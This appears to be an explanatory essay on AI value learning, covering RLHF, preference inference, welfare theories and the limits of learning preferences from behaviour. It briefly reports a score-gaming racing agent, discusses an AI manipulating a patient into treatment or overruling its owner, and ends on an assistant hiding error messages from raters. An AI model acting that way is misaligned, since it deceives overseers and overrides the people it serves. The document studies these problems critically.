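# Uninformed, manipulated and absent preferences in AI value learning

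## How does an AI learn values from people, and where can preferences fail it?

Value learning is the effort to have an AI system infer what it should aim for from people's choices, ratings and statements, instead of from a goal that a programmer writes down. Written goals have a poor record. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes CoastRunners, a racing game in which an artificial player trained to maximise its score drove in circles, scoring well but never finishing the race. The designers wanted it to race but had rewarded points. Learning from people offers a way around this problem, because nobody has to spell out in advance everything they care about. But the system then depends on what people prefer, or seem to prefer, and those preferences have faults of their own.

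### Preferences, utility functions and reward models

Preferring one option to another means wanting it more or judging it better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) stress how little information a preference contains. Mathematically, it is an ordering of two options, which does not include the reasons behind it. Someone who takes the train instead of the plane may be short of money, afraid of flying or worried about the climate, and the record of the choice is the same in each case.

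A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, such a function exists and the person chooses as if to maximise its expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, extends the idea to complete futures, describing our objectives as preferences among gambles over everything that might happen from now on. Real people's preferences are not that complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. That person may be unable to rank the two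 and yet not be indifferent between them, and no utility function can represent this.

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output, usually a piece of text, and returns a score predicting how strongly people would prefer it. Engineers fit it to the recorded judgements of whichever people they asked.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error towards a higher numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave the method its standard form for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

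1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, the contractors ranked them, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 with no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

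The second step needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Training does the reverse calculation, looking for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

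That fit leaves out what the raters knew and how strongly they felt. Suppose 46 of the 100 raters know the subject and all choose A, while the other 54 have no idea and toss a coin. The expected count is again 73 to 27, so the reward model ends up with the same gap as it would if 100 well-informed people had disagreed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons may also hide how intense a preference is. A rater who finds B slightly worse and a rater who finds it appalling each contribute one vote for A.

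In the third step, the training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the model close to the starting model, and a small β lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation exploits its errors. The penalty does not address errors in the human judgements themselves, which the reward model may have learned perfectly.

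The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Another group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

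Developers still use comparisons, as they did in 2022, but now alongside other methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps updating, places RLHF within a longer sequence of "post-training", in which developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. In others, a second language model does the judging, which is cheap but may pass on that model's biases. Preferences now matter less for questions with a checkable answer, but questions about what is helpful, kind or fair have no such answer, so training on them still depends on somebody's judgement.

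### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain people's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. Gabriel cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's finding that, for any given behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make it optimal (a function that assigns zero to everything is always among them). To choose among these functions, the researcher has to assume something about how rational people are. Russell observes that a machine programmed to assume perfect rationality might well infer that someone who lost at chess wanted to lose. The common remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. With two options, this assumption reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that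 human mistakes are often systematic. People react to how a question is framed and misjudge small probabilities. A model that allows only for random error will therefore treat a consistent mistake as a preference.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has built the best-known general proposal on this foundation. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he sets out three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour, in which he includes commands, requests, permissions and even inaction.

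Most of the safety benefit comes from the second principle. Suppose a robot believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot first lets the owner approve the plan or switch it off, and she knows what she wants, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, and the expected value rises to 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. But if the owner doesn't know what she wants and decides by tossing a coin, waiting for her is worth only 1, less than acting without her. The simplest version of Russell's framework assumes a human who knows her own preferences. He points to extensions for people who are irrational or unsure of their preferences, and his list of open problems includes preferences that change, or that a machine might mould to make them easier to satisfy.

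### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much these problems matter depends on how much the system is supposed to learn. Narrow value learning aims to learn what people want within one task, such as how they like their documents summarised. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what people value overall, well enough for an AI to act on it in every part of life. Russell's first principle, read literally, is ambitious. So is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that reward learning suits only narrow tasks and settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other on a single scale. Researchers developed RLHF on narrow tasks such as Atari games and summarisation, and developers then applied it to assistants that people consult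 about their health and their marriages. In a summary, a badly founded preference leads to a few clumsy sentences, but such errors become more serious as the system covers more of a person's life.

### What an AI could be aligned with

Preferences are only one candidate for what an AI should follow, and Gabriel distinguishes six. If a smoker asks a household AI to order cigarettes, for example, what the AI should do can depend on which of the six it follows.

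1. Instructions. The AI orders cigarettes, in whatever quantity a literal reading allows. King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, is Gabriel's warning here.
2. Expressed intentions. It orders the man's usual brand in a sensible amount. This demands a good grasp of language and custom, and the intention may still be harmful or misinformed.
3. Revealed preferences. It notices that he buys a packet every two days and keeps the cupboard full without being asked. Gabriel's complaint is that people choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and want less when they have learned to expect less.
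4. Informed preferences, which he also calls ideal preferences. It does what the man would want if he were rational and well informed, which may be to quit. It may also be to go on smoking, since full information is compatible with almost any goal.
5. Interests. It does what is objectively good for him and orders nothing. Gabriel finds less disagreement about the core elements of well-being than about what reason requires, but this target does not settle how to trade one person's interests against another's.
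6. Values. It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it, which might mean respecting his choice while keeping the smoke away from his children.

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that combine some of the others. The word "preference" covers at least two of the six targets on his list, and preferences are the raw data for most of the rest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of preference. An elicited preference is whatever a particular procedure obtains from someone. A welfare preference concerns how that person's own life goes, leaving other people aside. An all-things-considered preference also takes in moral and social considerations. In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may predict the users' enjoyment fairly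 well but still be a poor guide to what they would think right once they considered the stories' authors.

With three options, each of the three kinds of preference can favour a different one. Suppose a paid rater must choose among three replies to a request for a bedtime story. One is long and tidy, one closely copies a story by her favourite living author, and one is a short original. She is in a hurry and her guidelines reward thoroughness, so she marks the long one best. At home she would most enjoy the copy. If asked to weigh everything, including the author's claim to her own work, she would pick the short original. A reward model trained on her answer learns to score longer replies higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, saying that RLHF ratings are mostly judgements of how well an output meets a given standard, such as harmlessness, rather than the raters' own preferences.

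### Standing, measurement and aggregation

An AI that affects many people, rather than the one person discussed so far, raises further choices. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these into three kinds. They are standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them into one guide for action).

Baum uses self-driving cars as an example, citing a study which found that energy use per mile varied by 13% with the way the car was programmed to drive. A car that learns its driving style only from its occupants denies standing to everyone else who has to live with the pollution. The result also depends on how the car measures preferences. An environmentalist who drives fast would get a car that speeds if it learned from her driving, but one that saves energy if it learned from a questionnaire. Both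 methods are easy to build, and a designer could defend either as finding her true view. Research on how much people discount the future shows how large this problem can be. A review of 41 studies reported annual discount rates from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Baum attributes much of that spread to differences in method.

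Combining people's preferences can fail even when each person's preferences are clear. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no favourite. Harsanyi's theorem, the usual argument for adding up utilities, takes both the list of people and their utilities as given. A system can also give some people more weight by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so the users who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities.

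Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure for settling the three questions already contains an answer to them. Before an AI can ask people who should have standing, someone must decide which people it asks, how it asks them and how it combines their answers. Democracies face the same problem when they vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

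The argument establishes that designers must supply a starting answer, so they cannot build an ethical AI without making ethical decisions. But it does not follow that the starting answer fixes the outcome. In the suffrage example, an electorate that excluded women eventually voted to include them, and Baum accepts that consulting society reduces how far designers impose their own views. A bad starting answer is much harder to correct for animals and people not yet born, however, because they cannot march, write or argue as women could with the men who held the vote.

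Baum's scheme also helps classify the ways preferences go wrong. Uninformed preferences are failures of measurement. The person has standing and gives an answer, but the answer reflects a guess or a false belief. Manipulated preferences also belong under measurement, but a survey may accurately record what a person wants after years of propaganda. It has failed only if the aim was to find what she would want without the propaganda, and whoever sets that aim has already moved past revealed preferences on Gabriel's list.

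Designers who distrust some people's answers can also refuse to count those people, which turns a problem of measurement into one of standing. Electoral law excludes children in this way, on the grounds that they lack the capacity to judge. About a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum was writing.

For absent parties, such as future people or animals, somebody must first decide whether they count at all, and only then how to learn what they want. Researchers cannot survey animals, but they can observe their behaviour and scan their brains. People who do not yet exist have no behaviour to observe, so Baum sees little alternative to a proxy, a person or system that states preferences on their behalf. Someone must then choose the proxy and decide how to measure the proxy's views.

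## Does getting what one prefers make one better off?

An AI that learns people's preferences perfectly will benefit them only if getting what they prefer is good for them. According to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, it always is, because something is good for a person to the extent that it satisfies their preferences. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it, which can differ from how admirable or useful the life is.

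### What the theory claims

Philosophers usually state the theory in terms of desires. Desires have strengths, and someone who wants A more strongly than B prefers A. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the simplest version in three claims:

1. Each time a person gets something she wants for its own sake, that is good for her in itself. Each time she fails to get it, that is bad for her in itself.
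2. The size of the benefit or harm equals the strength of the desire.
3. The welfare in a life, or in part of one, is the sum of these benefits minus the sum of these harms.

One version of the desire theory counts the desires people actually have, whereas informed-preference theories count what people would want if they knew more. On this version, getting something makes a person better off only if she wants it for its own sake. Someone who switches on a CD player to hear a band benefits from hearing the band and gains nothing extra from switching on the player. The person must also still want the thing when she gets it, so fame that comes after she has stopped caring about it does her no good.

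Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes the theory's best motivation from the philosopher Peter Railton. Whatever is good for someone must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive, or her own good would be alien to her. On this view, nobody has to impose a list of good things on people who care about none of them. The theory has also appealed to economists because, if choices reveal preferences, they can measure welfare by watching what people choose. But Heathwood remarks that making welfare easy to measure is no sign that a theory is true.

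The main rivals to preference theories are hedonism and objective-list theories. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) made this classification standard. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. The theories disagree about a man whose friends deceive him and who never finds out. A hedonist thinks he is no worse off if his experiences are as pleasant as they would otherwise have been. A preference theorist thinks he is worse off because he wanted not to be deceived. An objective-list theorist thinks he would be worse off even if he didn't mind being deceived.

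### From the theory to an instruction for AI

A theory of welfare does not by itself tell an AI to do anything. To reach the conclusion that an AI should satisfy human preferences, the argument needs two more premises:

- The welfare premise: something makes a person better off to the extent that it satisfies her preferences.
- The duty premise: an AI should make people as well off as it can.
- The learning premise: the preferences that determine welfare are the ones an AI can learn from people's choices and answers.
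- The conclusion: an AI should satisfy the preferences it learns from people's choices and answers.

Most of the philosophical counterexamples target the welfare premise. Several of the replies save it only by making the learning premise harder to believe.

### The stranger on the train

In the case known as the stranger on the train, Parfit imagines meeting someone with an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. If satisfying any preference makes a person better off, the cure improved Parfit's life. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the unrestricted theory, which is the welfare premise as it stands.

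The case gives an AI no reason to leave the stranger ill, since the stranger gains a great deal from the cure. But it shows how an AI could miscount benefits. Suppose a film star and an unknown patient need the same scarce drug, and each has a preference of strength 1,000 to live. If 5,000 fans each have a preference of strength 1 that the star live, the totals are 6,000 for the star and 1,000 for the patient. The AI would favor the star because it counted the fans' preferences as benefits to the fans, even if they never heard what happened.

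One repair is to count only desires about one's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. He tests it on a parent living in exile who will never hear from his children again. On this theory, the parent's life does not go worse if an avalanche kills one of them. It does go worse if the children's lives fail because he brought them up badly, since he wanted to be a successful parent. Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. A fan who wants nothing more than for her team to win surely gains when it does, although her desire is not about her own life.

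In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett instead asks for whose sake someone has the desire. A mother can want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own, and the award would be part of her welfare only if she wanted it for her own sake. This handles the case of the stranger well, but it creates a problem for the learning premise, because a mother cheering at a prize-giving looks the same in both cases.

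Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives a more radical answer. He identifies pleasure with the subjective satisfaction of desire, roughly wanting something while believing that one has it, and argues that the best desire theory and the best hedonism are the same theory. On this theory, the stranger's cure does not benefit Parfit, because he never learns of it. But the theory also implies that the man with deceitful friends is no worse off for being deceived, and that an AI following it could do as much good by convincing people that their wishes had come true as by granting those wishes.

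### The addict

In the next case, which is about adding desires up, Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is not painful unless it goes unmet for an hour, and he will keep you supplied for life. The injections bring no pleasure, and the rest of your day is unchanged. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you will always mildly regret it.

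Suppose we measure welfare by adding up the strength of a person's satisfied desires and subtracting the strength of their regrets. If an addict satisfies a craving of strength 50 each morning and has a regret of strength 5 each day, every day adds 45 to their welfare, and thirty years of addiction make them much better off. Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony strongly desires that it stop and would also prefer not to have that desire, so the rule would imply that agony is not bad for them.

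He himself suggests counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and that preference already takes the morning cravings into account. He supports this view with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. If we add up daily satisfactions, the endless life must eventually come out ahead, but most people would probably prefer the fifty years.

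Global preferences also create a problem. Heathwood describes someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five others. Of the lives open to him, he most prefers the one that ends there, so a theory based on global preferences seems to imply that dying was best for him. Summing avoids this, since he loses all the satisfactions of the years he would have had, but summing also implies that the addiction was a benefit. Heathwood concludes that either approach avoids one of these problems but faces the other.

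### Radios, pizza and two senses of wanting

Warren Quinn imagined a man in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn thought this state gave the man no reason to turn on radios. His argument was about reasons for action, but Heathwood extends it to welfare, since the man would have a reason to turn on a radio if doing so benefited him. An AI using inverse reinforcement learning would observe the effort he puts into turning on radios and infer that having them on matters a great deal to him. A robot trying to help would then turn on radios for him.

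Self-sacrifice also poses a problem for the view that getting what one prefers makes one better off. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You claim to be full, your friend eats it, and you crave it all evening without ever wishing you had chosen differently. On this view, if you chose what you most wanted, giving up the slice was in your own interest, and it is hard to see what you sacrificed.

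Heathwood answers both cases by separating two senses of "want". People want something in the behavioural sense if they are disposed to try to get it, and they want most whatever they would choose. They want something in the sense he calls genuine attraction if they find it appealing, look forward to it or feel some enthusiasm for it. He holds that only genuine attraction bears on welfare. Turning on radios doesn't appeal to Quinn's man, so it does him no good. The pizza did appeal to you, so you gave something up. If the addict takes his dose without any enthusiasm, he gains nothing from it. If the drug does appeal to him and has no side effects, Heathwood accepts that supplying it is like introducing him to a new food or hobby.

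The distinction also affects how strong a desire is. At a museum, a woman called Lois overhears someone say that being eaten by a dinosaur would be horrible, and she agrees. She would give up more to avoid that than to satisfy almost any other desire she has that day, but forming the desire and having it satisfied leaves her no better off. The desire is among her strongest if we measure strength by her hypothetical choices, but very weak if we measure it by her feelings, because she knows she won't be eaten.

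Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, warns against defining preferences to exclude moral commitments. Keeping a commitment that conflicts with one's preferences would then always make one worse off, but he thinks doing right is sometimes good for people. Heathwood's version partly avoids this problem because it doesn't exclude desires merely for being moral. Someone who would feel ashamed of eating the slice and would enjoy seeing her friend eat it may well be better off giving it away.

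His restriction may still exclude too much. He considers a being that plays chess to win but feels no attraction to anything, and he accepts that winning does it no good. That seems right for a chess computer, but it is harder to accept that success does no good for a severely depressed woman who works hard for her children's future and can't feel glad about it.

Heathwood concedes that genuine attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, since people can choose things that don't genuinely attract them. This is a major problem for value learning. Raters comparing chatbot answers, shoppers and drivers all show which option they are disposed to pick. If Heathwood is right, the welfare premise is true of genuine attraction, which these choices only partly capture.

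### Bad desires and the duty premise

Many philosophers reject the actual-preference theory because people want things that are bad for them. Heathwood (2005) defends the theory by distinguishing what is bad in itself from what is bad overall. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Quenching his thirst is good for him, adding perhaps 5 units to his welfare, but the illness that follows frustrates many other desires, subtracting perhaps 40. The theory therefore correctly implies that drinking makes him worse off overall, by 35 units, and this result does not depend on what he would want if he knew about the pollution.

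Heathwood treats artificial desires in the same way. If a man buys a useless gadget after watching late-night advertisements and loses interest once it arrives, he gains nothing, because he no longer wants it. If buying it wrecks his budget, he is worse off overall. If he can afford it and stays pleased with it, Heathwood says he has benefited and it would be paternalistic to deny this. This reply is harder to defend for preferences that people form by adjusting to hardship, since the person may stay content and have few other desires left to frustrate.

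The defence supports the theory more than it supports building an AI that does whatever people ask, since such an AI would still hand over the river water. To maximise a person's satisfaction, an AI would have to predict how each choice affects all her later desires, including ones she doesn't have yet. So even on the simplest version of the theory, a person's present choice can be a poor guide to her welfare.

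Heathwood also considers a terrorist who wants above all to see children suffer, and succeeds. He accepts that the man's life is going well for him, and thinks this is part of what makes the situation so unjust. But he denies that anyone ought to let the man continue, since a theory of welfare alone doesn't imply anything about what is morally right. Similarly, he says that the man in John Rawls's example, who wants only to count blades of grass, may be well off and still lack achievement, which people also care about in a life. Anyone who defends the welfare premise this way has to qualify the duty premise, because an AI that only maximised welfare would count the terrorist's satisfaction as a reason to help him.

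### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, discuss cost-benefit analysis, in which economists value a policy by what people would pay for it. They argue that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people often care about things other than their own interests and often have false beliefs. But they think people's preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for them when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, which requires being well enough informed. Economists can then use preferences as evidence about welfare without settling what welfare is. Hausman goes further and denies that satisfying even informed and rational preferences constitutes welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the opposite view.

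The evidential view explains all the cases so far. Wishing for a stranger's recovery and giving up the last slice provide little evidence about one's own welfare because neither is self-interested. The thirsty man's preference is poor evidence because he is misinformed, and the radio man's because he is not judging his interests at all.

Treating preferences as evidence of what makes people better off would also change how an AI behaves. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to move her savings into a particular fund. She may have compared the options carefully, misread the fees, or picked the fund because her brother sells it. An AI whose goal was to satisfy her preference would buy the fund in all three cases. An AI that treated the preference as evidence would give it full weight only in the first case. In the other two, it would look at the fees, her plans and how she felt about earlier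 decisions. It would also gain nothing by persuading her to want whatever is easiest to supply, because changing her preference would not in itself make her better off.

The cost is a weaker reason for the AI to defer to her. Recall the robot in Russell's argument, whose plan is worth +10 to its owner if good and −10 if bad. Let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and q the chance that the owner judges it correctly, whichever it is. Then

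value of acting at once = 10(2p − 1)

value of letting her decide = 10(p + q − 1).

Letting the owner decide is better only when the probability that she is right, q, is greater than the probability that the robot's plan is right, p. A robot that is 60% sure of its plan does better to wait for an owner who is right 70% of the time, but a robot that is 95% sure does worse to wait for one who is right 90% of the time. When the goal is to satisfy her preferences, q is usually high, because she knows better than anyone what she prefers. But q may be much lower when the goal is her welfare, and a capable AI could often be more confident in its own judgement than in hers. The evidential view corrects for her mistakes, but it gives the AI more occasions to overrule her.

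The AI also needs some basis for setting q. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best evidence available. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, claims that the evidential account supports preference measures no more than any other measure of well-being. If a woman's choices suggest that she is better off but her reported happiness suggests that she is worse off, someone must decide which to trust, and it is difficult to see how they could do so without some view of what welfare is. The evidential account avoids the counterexamples by not saying what welfare is, but an AI acting on the account would often need to know.

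### A refusal as something to respect

All of this assumes that a person's choices matter because they contribute to her welfare or reveal something about it. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) draws on Immanuel Kant to reject that assumption in Russell's approach. People look for efficient ways to satisfy the preferences they have by nature, but they can also choose their ends and act for moral reasons. Kant held that this capacity is the foundation of their moral and legal rights.

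In Wright's example, a patient declines a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, though she knows the treatment would serve her overall good. A preference-satisfying AI might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into having it. Wright would have the AI respect her refusal first, and only then help her overcome her fear. The preference-satisfying AI might offer the same help, but it would value her agreement only as a means to her overall good. The objection is to the duty premise, but it applies at least as strongly to the evidential view, which allows an AI to discount a frightened patient's refusal as weak evidence.

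A defender of Russell can reply that people also have preferences about how others treat them. The preferences in his account are over complete futures, so a future in which someone tricks the patient into treatment differs from one in which she agrees to it. If she hates being manipulated, an AI that satisfies preferences has a reason not to manipulate her. Wright anticipates this reply but thinks such an AI would still, at best, treat her like a child refusing her medicine.

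The reply does protect the patient in many cases, but not when she values the treatment more than she minds being tricked. If being tricked counts as a loss of 30 for her and the treatment as a gain of 50, tricking her satisfies her preferences better overall. A defender may say that these numbers are hers, so she has already accepted the trade. If instead she would accept no trade at all, the mathematics cannot represent her preferences, since one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions rules out a preference that no amount of anything else could outweigh. Designers could add a fixed rule against overriding refusals, but then the AI would no longer be aiming only at satisfying preferences. Without such a rule, the patient is protected only if she objects to being manipulated. A woman brought up to let others decide for her may not object at all, and an AI that counts only her preferences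 would then have no reason to avoid manipulating her.

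## What should an AI infer from ignorant or improvised answers?

An AI that ought to follow someone's preferences must work out what they are, and people's choices and answers can mislead it in different ways. If a man with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing that it contains nuts, his false belief hides his stable preference not to fall ill. When a researcher asks someone whether a singer is a good role model, that person may never have considered the question and may form a view while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Someone who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" from 1 to 100 may hold no view at all, before or after answering. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

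### Choices made under a false belief

Suppose Anna has to choose between two boxes. Box 1 is labeled tea but contains coffee, and box 2 is labeled coffee but contains tea. She takes box 1. An observer who knows the contents wants to find out which drink she prefers. The observer starts with even odds on tea and coffee, and assumes that Anna has a 0.9 chance of choosing the box she thinks holds the drink she prefers.

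An observer who ignores her beliefs sees her take coffee and concludes with probability 0.9 that she prefers coffee. A more careful observer gives a probability of 0.8 to her trusting the label and 0.2 to her knowing the contents. Then

P(takes box 1, if she prefers coffee) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

P(takes box 1, if she prefers tea) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

With even prior odds, the probability that she prefers coffee is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.74) = 0.26, so the two observers reached opposite conclusions from the same choice.

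Watching Anna for longer may not help. If she takes box 1 ten times to give to friends and never opens it, the observer who ignores her beliefs becomes almost certain that she prefers coffee. The careful observer's probability that she prefers coffee falls to 0.20, the probability they initially gave to her knowing the contents. A choice she makes after tasting the drink is much more useful. If she takes box 1 again, the careful observer's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.76, and if she switches to box 2, it falls to 0.04.

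*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. The paper's program starts with many possible descriptions of a person, each specifying what she values, what she believes, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own temptations and how randomly she acts. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each description's probability, given her choices.

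In one model of impatience, a person values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. Someone with k = 1 values $110 tomorrow at $55 today, so she takes $100 now instead. But she values $110 in 31 days at $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days at only $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30.

The researchers tested the program on simple maps with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and some doughnut shops. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by a long route that avoided a doughnut shop. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, since the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation, whereas counting visits would suggest that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 volunteers who saw the same routes, 54% agreed with the program, with a margin of error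 of 7 points, so it is unclear whether most people would.

In another test the noodle shop was closed, and the program allowed that the person might have set out for noodles without knowing this. Volunteers suggested the same explanation unprompted. These comparisons show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble a human onlooker's, but onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues thought later work should find a better standard than onlookers' judgments.

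### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

The careful observer assumed that Anna takes what she thinks she prefers with probability 0.9. If we change this to 0.1, so that she usually takes what she thinks she doesn't want, the same choice gives a probability of 0.74 that she prefers coffee. We can't tell from her later choices which assumption is right, because a person who wants tea and usually picks what she wants behaves like one who wants coffee and usually picks what she doesn't want.

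Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to determine what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Even if an AI knew what she would do in every possible situation, every reward function would fit, because each can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour. Whatever the AI then does on her behalf, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the largest possible loss.

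A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They find that three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate, are among the simplest:

- Anna wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward function is.
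- Anna wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other action, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- Anna wants to avoid everything she does. Her reward function gives −1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other action, and her planner always chooses the worst option.

Any explanation of Anna's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three absurd explanations contain little more than that. A sensible explanation also has to specify her biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such details to argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language,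 since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

The difficulty would remain even if the conjecture were false. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation, we get another explanation that is about as simple and fits just as well, but in which Anna wants the opposite.

People infer what others want every day, so they must be making assumptions that go beyond behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice and observation alone cannot supply them. If we assume people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can reject both the Anna who always chooses the worst option and the reversed version of the sensible explanation. If we assume people sometimes make mistakes, we can reject the Anna who wants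 to do exactly what she does. Evans and colleagues relied on both assumptions when they allowed for only a few kinds of error.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though her goals in them are opposite. We could tell them apart by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we already knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

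The normative assumptions are easy to accept in Anna's case, because nobody seriously thinks that she hates everything she chooses. They are harder to agree on for a man who smokes every day and says he wishes he could quit. An AI would infer that he wants to quit if it relies on what he says, but that he wants to smoke if it relies on his habits. Observing him for another year would not settle which to rely on. Psychologists have also found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a designer's assumptions may differ from the user's.

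### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person who rates an AI's work can be in Anna's position, except that the AI writes the label. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install the software, or tried, failed and hid the message.

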